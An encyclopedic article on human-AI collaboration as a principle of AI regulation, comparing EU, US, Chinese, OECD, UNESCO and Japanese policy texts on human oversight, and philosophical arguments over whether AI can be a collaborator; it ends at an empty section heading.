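# Human-AI collaboration as a principle of AI regulation

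## What the principle says and the terms it uses

Human-AI collaboration, as a principle of AI regulation, is the view that AI systems should assist people, and that people should make the consequential decisions and answer for the result. Versions of it appear in national strategies, ethics guidelines and statutes, often under related names such as "human-centric AI" or "human oversight". No treaty or statute gives the principle a standard wording, so its content varies from text to text. How binding it is depends on whether the text is a strategy, a guideline or a statute.

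### Three claims in one principle

In a hypothetical public benefits office that handles 1,000 claims a month, software reads each file and recommends "pay" or "refuse", and an officer signs the decision. If one officer signs them all in a working month of 140 hours, that officer has a little over eight minutes for each claim.

For this office, the principle consists of three claims. The complementarity claim is that AI should add to human work and ability, not replace them. The software gathers records and checks sums so that staff can spend their time on difficult files. The authority claim is that a human keeps the power to decide, to override the AI system and to stop it. The officer can sign "pay" where the software recommends "refuse", and somebody can switch the software off. The responsibility claim is that people and organisations, never the AI system, answer for the outcome, so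 that a claimant whom the office wrongly refuses has somebody to appeal against.

Each claim can hold while another fails. Suppose the office dismisses the caseworkers who used to interview claimants and keeps only enough officers to read and sign every file. The officers overrule the software when they disagree with it, and the office defends their decisions in court. The officers still have authority and the office still takes responsibility, but the software now does most of the work that people used to do.

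In another office the caseworkers stay, and the software frees them to spend longer with people whose circumstances are complicated. But they can sign a decision against the software's recommendation only after a manager unlocks the file, and the managers never do. The software complements the staff, and the office compensates people it wrongly refuses, but the caseworkers have a formal authority that they can't use in practice. Responsibility can also be the only thing missing. Caseworkers may use the software well and overrule it freely, yet a claimant who is wrongly refused may find that nobody has to answer for the mistake, because the office blames the software company and the company blames the caseworker who signed the decision.

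This division is an analytical aid, not a quotation from any law. Writers on the subject often combine the claims. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (Xu, 2026), a handbook chapter on designing AI around the people who use it, describes human-AI collaboration as a complementary partnership in which humans keep leadership and ultimate authority. This description covers complementarity and authority but not who is accountable for a bad outcome. Separating the claims is useful because they require different measures. For example, a rule that protects caseworkers' jobs does not strengthen an officer's power to overrule the AI, and a stop button does not give a wrongly refused claimant someone to sue.

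### Systems, agents, providers and deployers

Much of the vocabulary comes from the EU's 2024 AI Act. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online text, defines an AI system as a machine-based system, with some level of autonomy, that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Software that draws its recommendations from patterns in ten years of past benefit decisions fits this definition. A program that only applies a rule people wrote out in full, such as "refuse if monthly income exceeds the limit", does not fit it on the usual reading, because the program does not infer. Recommendations and decisions both count as outputs, so the benefits software is an AI system whether it advises an officer or issues payments by itself.

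An AI agent is an AI system that plans a series of actions and uses tools to carry them out, with little human input between steps. The EU legislators originally adopted 68 definitions in Article 3, none of them specifically for agents, and the term is used loosely elsewhere. In the benefits office, an agent would do more than recommend a decision. It might notice that a payslip is missing, write to the claimant to ask for it, look up an employer in a tax register, draft the decision letter and send the money. An officer who sees only the draft letter would miss the other four steps.

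The Act divides duties mainly between two parties. The provider is the body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer is the body that uses the system under its authority, except for personal, non-professional use. In the example, the software company is the provider and the benefits office is the deployer. The officer who signs is neither, because she works with the system under the office's authority. An office that commissions its own software and runs it under its own name is both provider and deployer.

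### Human oversight and the loop

Human oversight is the organised work of monitoring an AI system and correcting or stopping it. Policy writers commonly distinguish three arrangements for it, all based on the engineering concept of a control loop. In a control loop, a system acts, someone or something measures the result, and the next action takes that measurement into account.

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each output or action before it takes effect. datos.gob.es (2026), the Spanish government's open-data portal, describes the AI as suggesting and a person as validating or correcting before anything happens. In the benefits office as first described, each of the 1,000 recommendations a month needs a signature. With a human on the loop, a person watches the system run and can step in. The software would then send out decisions by itself, and each would take effect unless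 an officer following them on a screen noticed that it looked wrong and pulled it out.

A human in command is a person or body that decides whether, when and for what purposes the office uses the system. The head of the benefits office is in command if she can restrict the software to housing claims, bar its use for disability claims, or end the contract, even if she never opens a case file.

The three arrangements can be combined. The same office could let the software pay uncontested claims while an officer watches, require a signature for every refusal, and leave the choice of claim types to its head. Writers also define the arrangements differently. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), a paper on how such arrangements fail and who is then responsible, defines a human as in the loop when actively integrated into the AI's operational cycle. This is broader than a duty to approve, because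 a clerk who types in missing income figures halfway through the process would meet the definition without ever seeing the recommendation. Some authors add a fourth category, the human out of the loop, for systems that run with no direct human input or intervention.

The loop terms describe a person's position in the process but not how well the person does the job, so an officer who signs 1,000 recommendations unread is still in the loop. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, uses two terms for the quality of oversight (EDPS, 2025). Oversight is "meaningful" when a person is actively involved, is able to monitor the system in substance, and improves its decisions instead of completing a formality. It is "effective" when the person's involvement tangibly improves outcomes, for example by preventing harm or making decisions fairer.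 The two overlap, but "meaningful" emphasizes the overseer's position and activity, while "effective" emphasizes results. "Meaningful human control" is a separate term, with a longer history in philosophy and arms control, for control in which the system responds to relevant human reasons and a person who understands the system accepts responsibility for its conduct.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Researchers described it in aviation and other fields long before the present wave of AI. It has since entered legislation. In the European Commission's text, *Article 14* of the AI Act, which covers human oversight, describes it as a possible tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal article on that provision, treats automation bias as a concept legislators imported from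 outside the law.

The definition of automation bias depends on whether officers check the software's output, not on how often they agree with it. Suppose the software is right about 950 of the month's 1,000 claims. An officer who examines every file and agrees 950 times shows no automation bias. An officer who skips the letter at the back of a file because the screen already shows "refuse" does show it, even if the refusal is correct. The rate of agreement alone is therefore a poor measure of the bias. Finding out how often people over-rely on software in practice, and what reduces it, requires experiments.

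### Where the idea comes from

The division of labour behind the principle predates AI regulation by half a century. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) proposed a close partnership in which people would set the goals, formulate the hypotheses, fix the criteria and evaluate the results, while computers did the routine work in between. J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist who became one of the founders of interactive computing, drew part of his evidence from a record he kept of his own working hours in 1957. He found that he spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting ready to think, by finding information, calculating and plotting graphs. In one case he spent several hours putting six sets of measurements into comparable form and then needed only seconds to see the answer. He admitted that one subject was an inadequate sample.

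Licklider distinguished symbiosis from two other relations between people and machines. In the older one, a tool merely extends the human arm or eye, and the person supplies all the initiative. In the newer one, engineers try to automate a whole process, fall short, and leave human operators to do whatever the machine cannot. He wrote that those operators were there "more to help than to be helped". A benefits officer who only handles files that the software could not read is in much the same position.

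Licklider expected people to set the goals "at least in the early years", and he conceded that machines alone might dominate thinking in the distant future. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves before 1980. He took this to leave perhaps five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, and added that the fifteen might be ten or 500. His case rested on the different abilities of people, who were flexible and could deal with rare, unforeseen situations, and computers, which were fast and accurate. Later statements of the authority claim usually rest instead on who is entitled to decide.

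Engineers then turned the division of labour into a scale. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how operators control remote underwater vehicles at different degrees of automation, and became known for its ten levels of automation. At the lowest level, the person does the whole job until handing it to the computer to carry out. At the levels above, the computer offers options, then suggests one. At level five, it selects an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level six, it tells the person about the action early enough for the person to stop it. At the highest level, the computer decides whether to do the job and, if it does, whether to tell the person.

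Moving from level five to level six corresponds closely to moving from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. At level five, a benefits claim is neither paid nor refused until an officer approves the decision, whereas at level six the decision takes effect unless the officer objects. The scale describes these arrangements without ranking them, so a designer cannot use it to determine which level suits a benefits claim or an underwater valve.

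Engineers working on such vehicles also distinguished sharing control from trading it. An operator who shares control works on a task with the computer, which either reduces the operator's effort or extends what they can do. An operator who trades control hands the task to the computer, which serves as a backup or replacement. In these terms, the complementarity claim is a preference for reducing people's effort and extending what they can do over replacing them.

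Human oversight became a leading requirement of European AI policy in 2019. On 8 April, the independent High-Level Expert Group on AI presented its ethics guidelines, after a consultation on a first draft drew more than 500 comments. The summary on the European Commission's page *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) lists seven requirements, starting with "human agency and oversight". Under this requirement, AI systems should empower people to make informed decisions, and organisations should secure oversight through human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command approaches. Accountability for systems and their outcomes is the seventh requirement. The experts therefore put something close to the complementarity and authority claims under one requirement and the responsibility claim under another.

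### Strategies, guidelines and laws

A strategy is a government's plan that sets out its aims, spending and priorities. It may commit ministries to act, but it does not by itself place duties on a software company or give a claimant a right. An ethics guideline advises developers and users on how to behave. An organisation may adopt it, and a public buyer may write it into a contract, but ignoring it is not in itself illegal. A binding law creates duties that a court or regulator can enforce.

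The sentence "a human makes the final decision on every benefit claim" has different consequences depending on whether it appears in a strategy, a guideline or a statute. In a strategy, the benefits office can read it as a statement of what the minister wants. In a guideline, it is a standard to which critics can hold the office. In a statute, it may allow a claimant to have a refusal set aside because no human made the decision.

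The EU produced all three kinds of text within a few years. In June 2018 the Commission set up the expert group as part of its AI strategy and asked it for ethics guidelines and for policy and investment recommendations (Smuha, *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, 2019). The group delivered its revised guidelines in March 2019, according to the European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a Communication that states Commission policy but is not a legal act. In July 2020 the group turned the guidelines into a voluntary checklist for organisations to examine their own systems (High-Level Expert Group on AI, *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)*, 2020).

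The AI Act of 2024 is binding law. Article 14 applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and it requires providers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The article describes what overseers must be able to do, which includes understanding the system's limits, disregarding its output and stopping it safely. It does not use the three loop terms of 2019.

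## What policy documents mean by human-AI collaboration

Governments wrote about human-AI collaboration years before the EU made human oversight a legal duty for high-risk systems. Their documents use similar words for different purposes. Some are research plans, some are guidance for developers and users, and others are instructions to ministries to bring AI into more offices, schools and factories.

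### A research aim in the United States

The US federal government published national strategic plans for AI research and development in 2016, 2019 and 2023. In all three, Strategy 2 is to develop effective methods for human-AI collaboration. The 2016 plan introduced it with a forecast that most AI systems would collaborate with humans rather than replace them. The 2019 plan aimed at systems that complement and augment human abilities, and the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) kept that aim. The council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies, wrote the 2023 plan to steer their research spending, and the plan does not prohibit companies from selling fully automated software.

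The 2023 plan argues for complementarity on practical grounds. The council expected fully autonomous systems to remain crucial in automated factories, deep space and radioactive environments. For other work, from disaster recovery to scientific discovery, it judged that people and AI systems do best together. It also repeated three roles for AI in a team from the 2016 plan. An AI system can support a human decision-maker with side tasks such as retrieving information, or take over complex monitoring or diagnosis when the person has too much to attend to. It can also do the task in place of a person, for example where a nuclear control room needs a very fast response. The plan therefore counts some replacement of people as teamwork, and its list of collaboration types includes "pure AI decision-making".

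The authority claim appears in the plan mainly as a set of open questions. The council wanted to know how much control an AI system should have, when it should have it, and how control should pass between person and machine. It reported early research showing that a common safeguard, the "human in the loop", does not always catch errors or ensure sound decisions, though it can make an application look more robust or fair. The council was also unsure whether the large body of knowledge about human teams would apply to teams that include AI. It proposed research into collaboration partly because it did not assume that collaboration works.

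The Trump administration began work on a successor in April 2025, when it invited public comments on a new research plan. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 still described the research plan as forthcoming. The Action Plan promises that AI will complement Americans' work, not replace it. This complementarity claim is a promise about the economy, and it gives no worker a right to keep a task or override a system.

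### A feature of the technology in China

In China, the phrase first described how AI was developing. *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2019), from the National Governance Committee for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence, opens with a list of features of AI's new stage of development, including "human-machine coordination", cross-disciplinary integration and open, collective intelligence. Coordination between people and machines is not one of the eight principles that follow. The Chinese original, *新一代人工智能治理原则*, uses the phrase 人机协同 (*renji xietong*), which translators render in several ways. AGORA's *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), an English version in a database of AI policy documents, has "human-machine cooperation".

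Some of the eight principles resemble parts of the collaboration principle. The committee called for "human-machine harmony" and for systems that are more controllable and easier to audit and monitor. It also wanted accountability mechanisms to clarify the responsibilities of researchers, developers and users, which is close to the responsibility claim. But controllability here is something for developers to improve in their systems, and the text does not reserve any decision for a person. The principles address everyone concerned with AI development, and AGORA describes them as aspirational. A set of ethical norms followed in 2021 and dealt more directly with human control over AI and human responsibility for it. CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), a translation by a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the norms do not specify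 enforcement or punishments.

The phrase gained a larger role in August 2025, when China's State Council (2025), the executive branch of the central government, issued a policy directive titled Opinions on the "Artificial Intelligence+" initiative. The directive aims to spread AI through nearly every part of the economy and society, creating a smart economy and smart society "characterized by human-computer coordination", another translation of the same phrase.

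The Opinions then apply the phrase to particular fields. For employment, the State Council wants new organisational structures and management models for human-computer coordination, with AI agents in jobs that are dangerous or short of workers. For education, it wants teaching models such as "smart learning partners" and virtual teachers. For philosophy and the social sciences, it wants research methods to shift towards human-computer coordination. None of these passages specifies who decides when the person and the system disagree. A school could let a virtual teacher mark essays with or without a human teacher's approval, and either would fit the text.

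The section on work partly presents AI as a complement to human workers. The State Council wants AI to create jobs and strengthen existing ones, and it calls for training and measures to soften the effect on employment. It does not promise that people will keep their current tasks.

The State Council uses a stronger expression, "human-computer symbiosis", for social governance. The passage under this heading covers smart city infrastructure, AI products for rural areas, social experiments with AI, the supervision of public tenders, and government services with "proactive planning" and automated paperwork. Unlike Licklider's account of symbiosis, it does not reserve goal-setting for people. Proactive planning in a benefits office could mean software that finds eligible people before they apply, but the passage does not specify whether an officer must approve the payment.

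The Opinions are addressed to provincial governments and central ministries, and put the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, in charge of coordination. They therefore have authority within the administration as instructions from above, but they do not give a claimant a right to a human decision.

The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) from TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, separates coordination from control in much the same way as the 2019 principles. Its preface lists human-machine coordination among the characteristics of intelligent technologies that are releasing "enormous energy", with both opportunities and challenges for governance. One of the framework's five governance principles separately covers trustworthy use and preventing loss of control, which the committee treats as a danger that needs its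 own measures.

### The Chinese guideline that calls AI a tool

TC260 had published a more direct statement of human authority on 19 May 2026, in its *Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0*. The drafters included Tsinghua University, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek. *Guideline calls for human-centric AI* (Jiang and Shi, 2026), a China Daily report, quotes the document's call to ensure that "the leadership over AI applications belongs to humans". Under the guidelines, organisations should set up mechanisms for human control and intervention at key stages, and keep human judgment, supervision, intervention and correction in key processes so that AI does not excessively replace human decision-making.

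The guideline also describes AI as "a tool to assist real life", but as part of its advice to users, not as a general definition of AI's place in society. Jiang and Shi place the phrase beside recommendations to use AI in moderation, to understand emotional services properly, and to avoid addiction or the replacement of real relationships. This advice concerns people who turn to a chatbot for company every evening, and has little bearing on whether an officer or a program should decide a benefits claim. The passages on leadership and human judgment are the relevant ones for that question.

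TC260's own summary supports this reading. SESEC, a European standards project in China, published an unofficial English version as *Translation of Official Interpretation of TC260-005 Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2026). The seventh of the committee's nine principles is about controllability and trustworthiness, and is explained as "Control Remains with Humans". Human control is also one of the minimum requirements for everyone. Developers should also keep their systems transparent, controllable and traceable. Service providers should let people opt out and prepare for emergency intervention, and users should use applications rationally and obey the law. Mok's *Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0* (2026) summarises the text as advice to avoid blind reliance on AI and retain human judgment, which is close to a warning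 against automation bias.

The responsibility claim is less developed in the committee's summary. Traceability helps an investigator find out what happened, but the summary does not specify who must compensate a person harmed by an AI application. The guideline is also only a reference. SESEC's *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines* (2026) explains that the guideline creates no new rules but gathers existing law and mainstream industry practice into a general framework, especially for smaller companies.

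Later Chinese texts apply the authority claim to particular fields. TC260's draft guidelines for health care keep physicians as the decision-makers in medical practice, as LexisNexis' *TC260 Seeks Comments on Guidelines for the Security of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2026) reported in June. In November a subcommittee of the national science ethics committee published guidelines for research on intelligent robots. According to Gu's *智能机器人研发迎伦理指引 确保人类拥有必要干预和最终控制能力* (2026), they call for humans to have the necessary power to intervene in a robot's autonomous decisions and actions, and final control over them. Under their principle of responsibility, investigators should be able to trace failures. Research institutions and researchers may use the guidelines as a reference.

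China has also made binding rules on AI ethics, but these set procedures. The draft version, translated by CSET as *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, requires companies, universities and other organisations that create AI systems to set up ethics review committees or outsource the work to them. The government released the final trial version in April 2026. A committee might insist on human control in a project, but the duty to hold a review does not itself require leaving the decision to a person. In *China's new AI rules*, Zhao (2026) interprets three regulatory developments of July 2026, on ethics, agents and human-like AI, as sharing the principle that AI should assist people and not harm, deceive or exploit them. This is a lawyer's summary, so it is not evidence of the measures' wording.

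### Europe, the international organisations and Japan

The EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI came closer to a complete statement of the principle in its 2019 guidelines, although none of its requirements is called "collaboration". Under "respect for human autonomy", the group said that AI systems should augment, complement and empower people's cognitive, social and cultural skills, and that the division of functions between people and systems should leave people a meaningful opportunity to choose. The accountability requirement covers audits, reports of negative effects and redress for people who are harmed. The guidelines are voluntary and are meant for developers, deployers and users.

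The group wrote that human intervention in every decision cycle is in many cases neither possible nor desirable. It proposed that the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance the system needs. A benefits office that lets software pay uncontested claims by itself would have to test the software more thoroughly than an office whose officers approve each payment.

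The OECD's Recommendation on AI, which its member countries adopted in 2019 and revised in 2024, addresses governments and "AI actors", meaning organisations and individuals with an active role in an AI system's lifecycle. It lists the augmentation of human capabilities among the benefits that AI actors should pursue. The 2024 revision made the provisions on human control more specific. It replaced "capacity for human determination", one of the 2019 safeguards, with human agency and oversight, and added that people should be able to override, repair or decommission a system that risks causing undue harm. AI actors remain accountable for the proper functioning of their systems, according to their roles. The Recommendation is a political commitment and is not legally binding.

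UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence (2021), also non-binding, puts the most weight on responsibility. The member states agreed that it should always be possible to attribute ethical and legal responsibility to a natural person or an existing legal entity, and that AI systems should not receive legal personality. People may choose to hand control to an AI system in limited contexts because it works better, but the choice remains theirs, and as a rule they should not hand over life-and-death decisions. This is a version of human in command. A hospital could let software schedule its operating theatres without approving each slot, as long as people had chosen to use it for that and still answered for the results.

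Japan's government wrote explicitly about the division of roles. Its *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* (2019) state that people should judge and decide for themselves how to use AI, and they divide responsibility for the consequences among those who develop, provide and use it. That year, an expert conference at the communications ministry published *AI Utilization Guidelines*, whose principle of "proper utilization" calls for a proper assignment of roles between humans and AI systems. The guidance under that principle covers when a person should judge an AI system's output before it takes effect. The guidelines are voluntary and leave users to work out the right assignment for each case.

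### "Human-led collaboration" in academic work

In the academic literature, Xu's 2026 handbook chapter proposes "human-led collaboration" as one of nine guiding principles. It says that humans should direct and oversee collaboration with AI, "maintaining control and responsibility", and use AI to enhance their own capabilities. This definition combines all three claims in one sentence and so goes further than the chapter's description of the human-AI partnership, which left out accountability. Separate principles cover human augmentation, human controllability, and accountability and responsibility. The accountability principle gives operators and developers as examples of people who should be accountable, but it does not say how to divide a loss between them, which is the point in dispute when a benefits office and its software supplier blame each other.

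Even closely related papers use the phrase with different emphases. *Human-Centered AI Maturity Model (HCAI-MM)* (2025), by Winby and Xu, reproduces a 2024 version of the principle in which human-led collaboration is meant to improve productivity and effectiveness, and control is a separate principle. *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)* (2025), also by Xu, requires designers to preserve human authority and leadership in any collaboration and to define roles and responsibilities clearly. An organisation could claim success under the 2024 wording if output rose, but under the HC-HAII wording it would also have to show that its staff were still in charge.

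*Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) applies the idea to job design and warns against leaving people only marginal tasks. It also observes that handing tasks to AI can create new ones for people. If software gathers the records for a benefits claim, for example, an officer may have to learn to check whether it found the right ones. The complementarity claim is therefore harder to assess by counting the tasks people lose, because the quality of their remaining and new tasks also matters. These academic principles are proposals for designers and organisations, and they have no legal force unless legislation or a contract incorporates them.

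### Who collaborates with whom

In AI policy, "collaboration" often means organizations or countries working together, rather than people working with machines. Strategy 2 of the 2023 US plan is about human-AI collaboration. Strategy 8, on partnerships between government and business, involves collaboration with universities, industry and foreign partners, and Strategy 9 is about international collaboration in AI research. Counting the word in the plan to measure US interest in human-AI teams would therefore mix up three different subjects.

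The seventh of China's 2019 principles carries the same risk, since its official English title is "Open and Collaboration". In it, the National Governance Committee for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence encourages cooperation across disciplines and borders, and among governments, companies, research institutions and the public. Citing this principle as China's endorsement of human-AI collaboration would mean citing the wrong part of the document. UNESCO's principle of "multi-stakeholder and adaptive governance and collaboration" likewise concerns people and institutions that govern AI together.

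In some policy documents, "collaboration" refers to AI systems working with one another. Japan's *AI Utilization Guidelines* include a "principle of collaboration", under which providers and users should pay attention to how AI systems work together and to the risks that can arise or grow when they are connected. In the preface to its 2026 framework, TC260 describes the growing ability of AI agents to collaborate across applications. An agent collaborates in this sense when it copies a date from an email program into a calendar, whether or not a person is monitoring it.

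The Chinese word 协同 is a further difficulty because it can mean coordination of almost any kind. The same framework uses it in "human-machine coordination" and in a principle on combining technical and management measures for a "coordinated response" to risk. The State Council's "AI+" Opinions, under a heading about diversified and collaborative safety governance, call for a public safety system that encompasses "natural persons, digital humans, and intelligent robots". The passage does not put the people in charge of the machines.

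### Limiting AI and spreading it

The documents also differ in whom they address and how much force they have.

| Text | Main addressees | Claims | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Science and Technology Council, 2023 | Federal research agencies | Complementarity as an aim, authority as a research question | Guides spending |
| National Governance Committee for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence, 2019 | Everyone involved in AI development | Responsibility, with general controllability | Aspirational |
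| EU expert group, 2019 | Developers, deployers and users | All three | Voluntary |
| OECD, 2019 and 2024 | Governments and AI actors | All three | Political commitment |
| UNESCO, 2021 | Member states | Authority and responsibility above all | Non-binding |
| Japan's two texts, 2019 | Government, developers, providers and users | Authority and responsibility, with a division of roles | Non-binding |
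| State Council, 2025 | Provinces and ministries | Some complementarity | Instructions within government |
| TC260's ethics guideline, 2026 | Developers, service providers and users | Authority above all | Reference only |
| Xu, 2026 | Designers and organisations | All three | Academic proposal |

The EU, OECD and UNESCO texts use the idea of human-AI collaboration mainly to limit what organisations do with AI. They accept that AI can be useful, but say that somebody must be able to override the system or that somebody must answer for the harm. TC260's ethics guideline is similar in that it warns against the excessive replacement of human decisions.

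The "AI+" Opinions treat human-computer coordination mainly as a way to spread AI. The State Council wants the penetration rate of smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. It attaches safeguards, including monitoring for hallucinations and algorithmic bias, and wants AI in government to advance in a "safe, steady, and orderly fashion". But its numerical targets are for adoption, and it sets none for how many decisions people should review or how often they should be able to overrule a system. The US research plans fall between the two uses, since research that makes human-AI teams safer also makes it practical to use AI in more places.

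Both uses can apply in the same office. A Chinese city government could introduce AI agents in its benefits service to help meet the State Council's targets, and follow TC260's advice by having officers review every refusal. If the reviews slowed the service, the city would face more pressure to use AI than to keep the reviews, because the instruction to adopt AI comes from the central government, while the advice to keep human judgment comes from a reference document that creates no new rules.

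## Whether an AI system can be a collaborator

In policy documents, "collaboration" often describes an arrangement in which a person stays in charge of a machine. Between people, the word usually means something closer to a partnership. Some philosophers and computer scientists argue that an AI system cannot be a partner in that sense, and that calling it one does harm. Several writers have contributed to the argument, which has four steps:

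1. Collaboration in the full sense requires a shared goal, responsiveness to each other and a commitment to support each other.
2. An AI system cannot commit itself to anything, and nobody can hold it to a commitment.
3. "Collaborator" is therefore a figure of speech when people apply it to an AI system.
4. The figure of speech misplaces responsibility for mistakes, or hides the human labour behind the system.

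Someone could accept the first three steps and still see no reason to change the word. People say a computer "remembers" a password without misleading anyone. The case for changing a law's wording therefore depends on the claim about harm.

### What acting together requires

The account of collaboration behind the argument comes largely from Michael Bratman, a philosopher at Stanford University, who described "shared cooperative activity" in 1992. *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity* (Hoffman, 2003) lists its three features: the participants respond to each other's actions and intentions, are committed to the joint activity, and are committed to supporting each other. The commitment to support can be slight, since it is enough that each would help the other in some relevant situation.

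In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, a later lecture, Bratman constructs a shared intention from five elements, using the example of two people travelling together to Boston. Each intends that they make the trip together. Each also intends this to happen partly through the other's own intention, which rules out locking the other in the boot of a car. Their detailed plans fit together, and each adjusts to the other along the way. Other things being equal, each will keep to the plan if and only if the other does. All of this is largely in the open between them.

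The sceptical argument needs stricter conditions than these. Bratman claims that his conditions are sufficient for acting together but leaves open whether they are necessary, so a pair that fails one of them might still act together. He also identifies a shared intention by its function, which is to coordinate people's actions and plans and give them a framework for bargaining and deliberation. A shared intention need not involve moral obligation. Devotees of Ayn Rand, the novelist who championed self-interest, could play together in a string quartet while insisting that they owe each other nothing.

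Other philosophers require even less. Blomberg (2021) notes in *Intentional cooperation and acting as part of a single body* that young children appear to cooperate without the intentions about one another's intentions that Bratman's account requires. Fiebich and Gallagher count two people deliberately attending to the same thing as a basic joint action. If a toddler can cooperate without complex thoughts about other minds, a lack of such thoughts does not by itself rule out software as a collaborator. But a toddler who helps stack blocks wants the tower to go up, and it is much less clear that software wants anything.

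Many policy documents require unequal authority, which Bratman's central cases also exclude. *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention* (Bratman 2008) limits these cases to small groups without unequal authority, such as two people singing a duet, and leaves out an orchestra with a conductor. Under the authority claim, the person is in the conductor's position and the AI system in a player's. The comparison shows that the policy documents use "collaboration" for a relation between unequals. It does not prove that AI systems cannot collaborate, because orchestral players do collaborate in the everyday sense.

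Blomberg's distinction between partners and tools supports the same conclusion. People who cooperate cannot simply bypass each other's intentions by force. In his example, someone who handcuffs another person to a broken oven door to keep it shut is not cooking dinner with them. A stop button bypasses whatever an AI system was about to do, so legislators who require one are treating the system as a tool in at least this respect.

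### Whether software can make a commitment

Margaret Gilbert, a philosopher who has long debated these questions with Bratman, sets a stricter standard. In *Shared intention and personal intentions*, she argues that people share an intention if and only if they have jointly committed to intend something "as a body". The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Shared Intentionality* explains that such a commitment entitles each party to rebuke the other for not playing their part. A user can rebuke a chatbot and may get an apology, but the rebuke has none of its usual force because the chatbot has no wages, friendship or reputation at stake.

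Evans, Robbins and Bryson (2023), in *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?*, object to calling AI a collaborator because collaborators have, or behave as if they have, similar status, with comparable capacities for intentional action, moral agency or moral responsibility. An AI system may choose its means with considerable independence, but its ends are always chosen by at least one human, whose interests may differ from the user's. For example, a benefits officer may want the right answer on a difficult file while her managers have set the software to close files quickly. The paper describes workplace AI as mainly an extension of capital, not of labour, because employers will own and operate most people's AI "co-workers".

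A defender of AI collaborators can reply with a functional account of intention. On Bratman's view, a person's plan sets problems to solve, rules out incompatible options and stays fairly stable over time. An AI agent performs some of the same functions when it keeps a list of steps, drops those that conflict with its goal and resumes after an interruption. *Acting with AI* (Yao 2026), a paper on liability for harm caused by AI agents, accepts the resemblance but calls the result a "functional illusion" of shared activity. On this view, agents imitate responsiveness and persistence without having commitments, and users who mistake the imitation for commitment may check the agents' work less.

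*From Passive Tool to Socio-cognitive Teammate* (2025), on AI in education, makes a similar distinction. It accepts that an AI system can be a "functional" collaborator, but not an "authentic" one, because it lacks consciousness and cannot share mental states. That argument relies on a disputed view of machine minds. The argument that a system cannot be held to its commitments avoids this dispute, because a customer can enforce a promise about an agent's behaviour only against a person or company. The premise about commitment is therefore strong when applied to accountability, but weaker when applied to planning, where working with an AI system is more like human cooperation.

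### Tools and teammates

Ben Shneiderman, an American computer scientist, is a leading advocate of calling AI a tool. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of ideas about human-AI collaboration, quotes his plea to replace talk of "intelligent autonomous teammates" with descriptions of "powerful tool-like appliances". He expects this change to clarify responsibility and stop designers from imitating human abilities when computers have different strengths.

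According to McCarthy's *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024), Shneiderman treats automation and human control as separate dimensions and usually wants a high level of both. In such a system, the user previews an action, selects and starts it, and then manages it as it runs. A digital camera, one of the standard examples, can set the focus and exposure by itself, while the photographer decides when to take the picture.

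Critics reply that cameras and satellite navigation are too simple to represent the work people want AI teammates to do. They also say the tool camp assumes that a teammate must be like a human. Some researchers prefer to compare AI systems with working animals. A dog and its handler can search for explosives together, though neither could do the other's job.

Researchers also disagree about how much a teammate must be able to do. Groom and Nass argued in 2007 that machines did not qualify, because they lacked robust mental models and had little self-awareness. Their conditions included sharing a goal and a mental model, trusting one another, and putting the group's needs before one's own. The last condition presupposes that the machine has needs. Other researchers require only that a system can make decisions or act within its field, respond to new problems and coordinate with others. Many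 current AI agents could plausibly meet that standard. A third group avoids such labels and studies the "joint activity" of people and machines, measuring how well the whole team performs. This approach is useful for testing a system, but a team's score does not show who is to blame when the team fails.

Researchers also apply the teammate label broadly. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026) cites a review by Hughes and Habli of 53 experiments, nearly half of which studied an assistant that acted only when the user started an exchange. *Out of sync* (2026), a five-week study of an AI teammate, observes that much of what is called human-AI collaboration is consultation, delegation or instruction. The sceptics are right that the word is figurative for these set-ups.

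However, calling AI a tool does not guarantee good oversight. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* points out that people who use a powerful tool assume that its functions are reliable, so they have no routines to compensate for its faults. A benefits officer who thinks of the software as a pocket calculator has little reason to check its recommendations. *Human Tool* (2026) proposes reversing the roles, so that an AI system runs the workflow and calls on people as tools when it needs them. It reports better performance than with the usual arrangement.

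McCarthy finds the teammate metaphor persuasive and warns that users will tend to see AI systems as teammates whatever designers call them. If he is right, changing the word in a statute will have little effect on how an officer treats the software.

### The labour behind the machine

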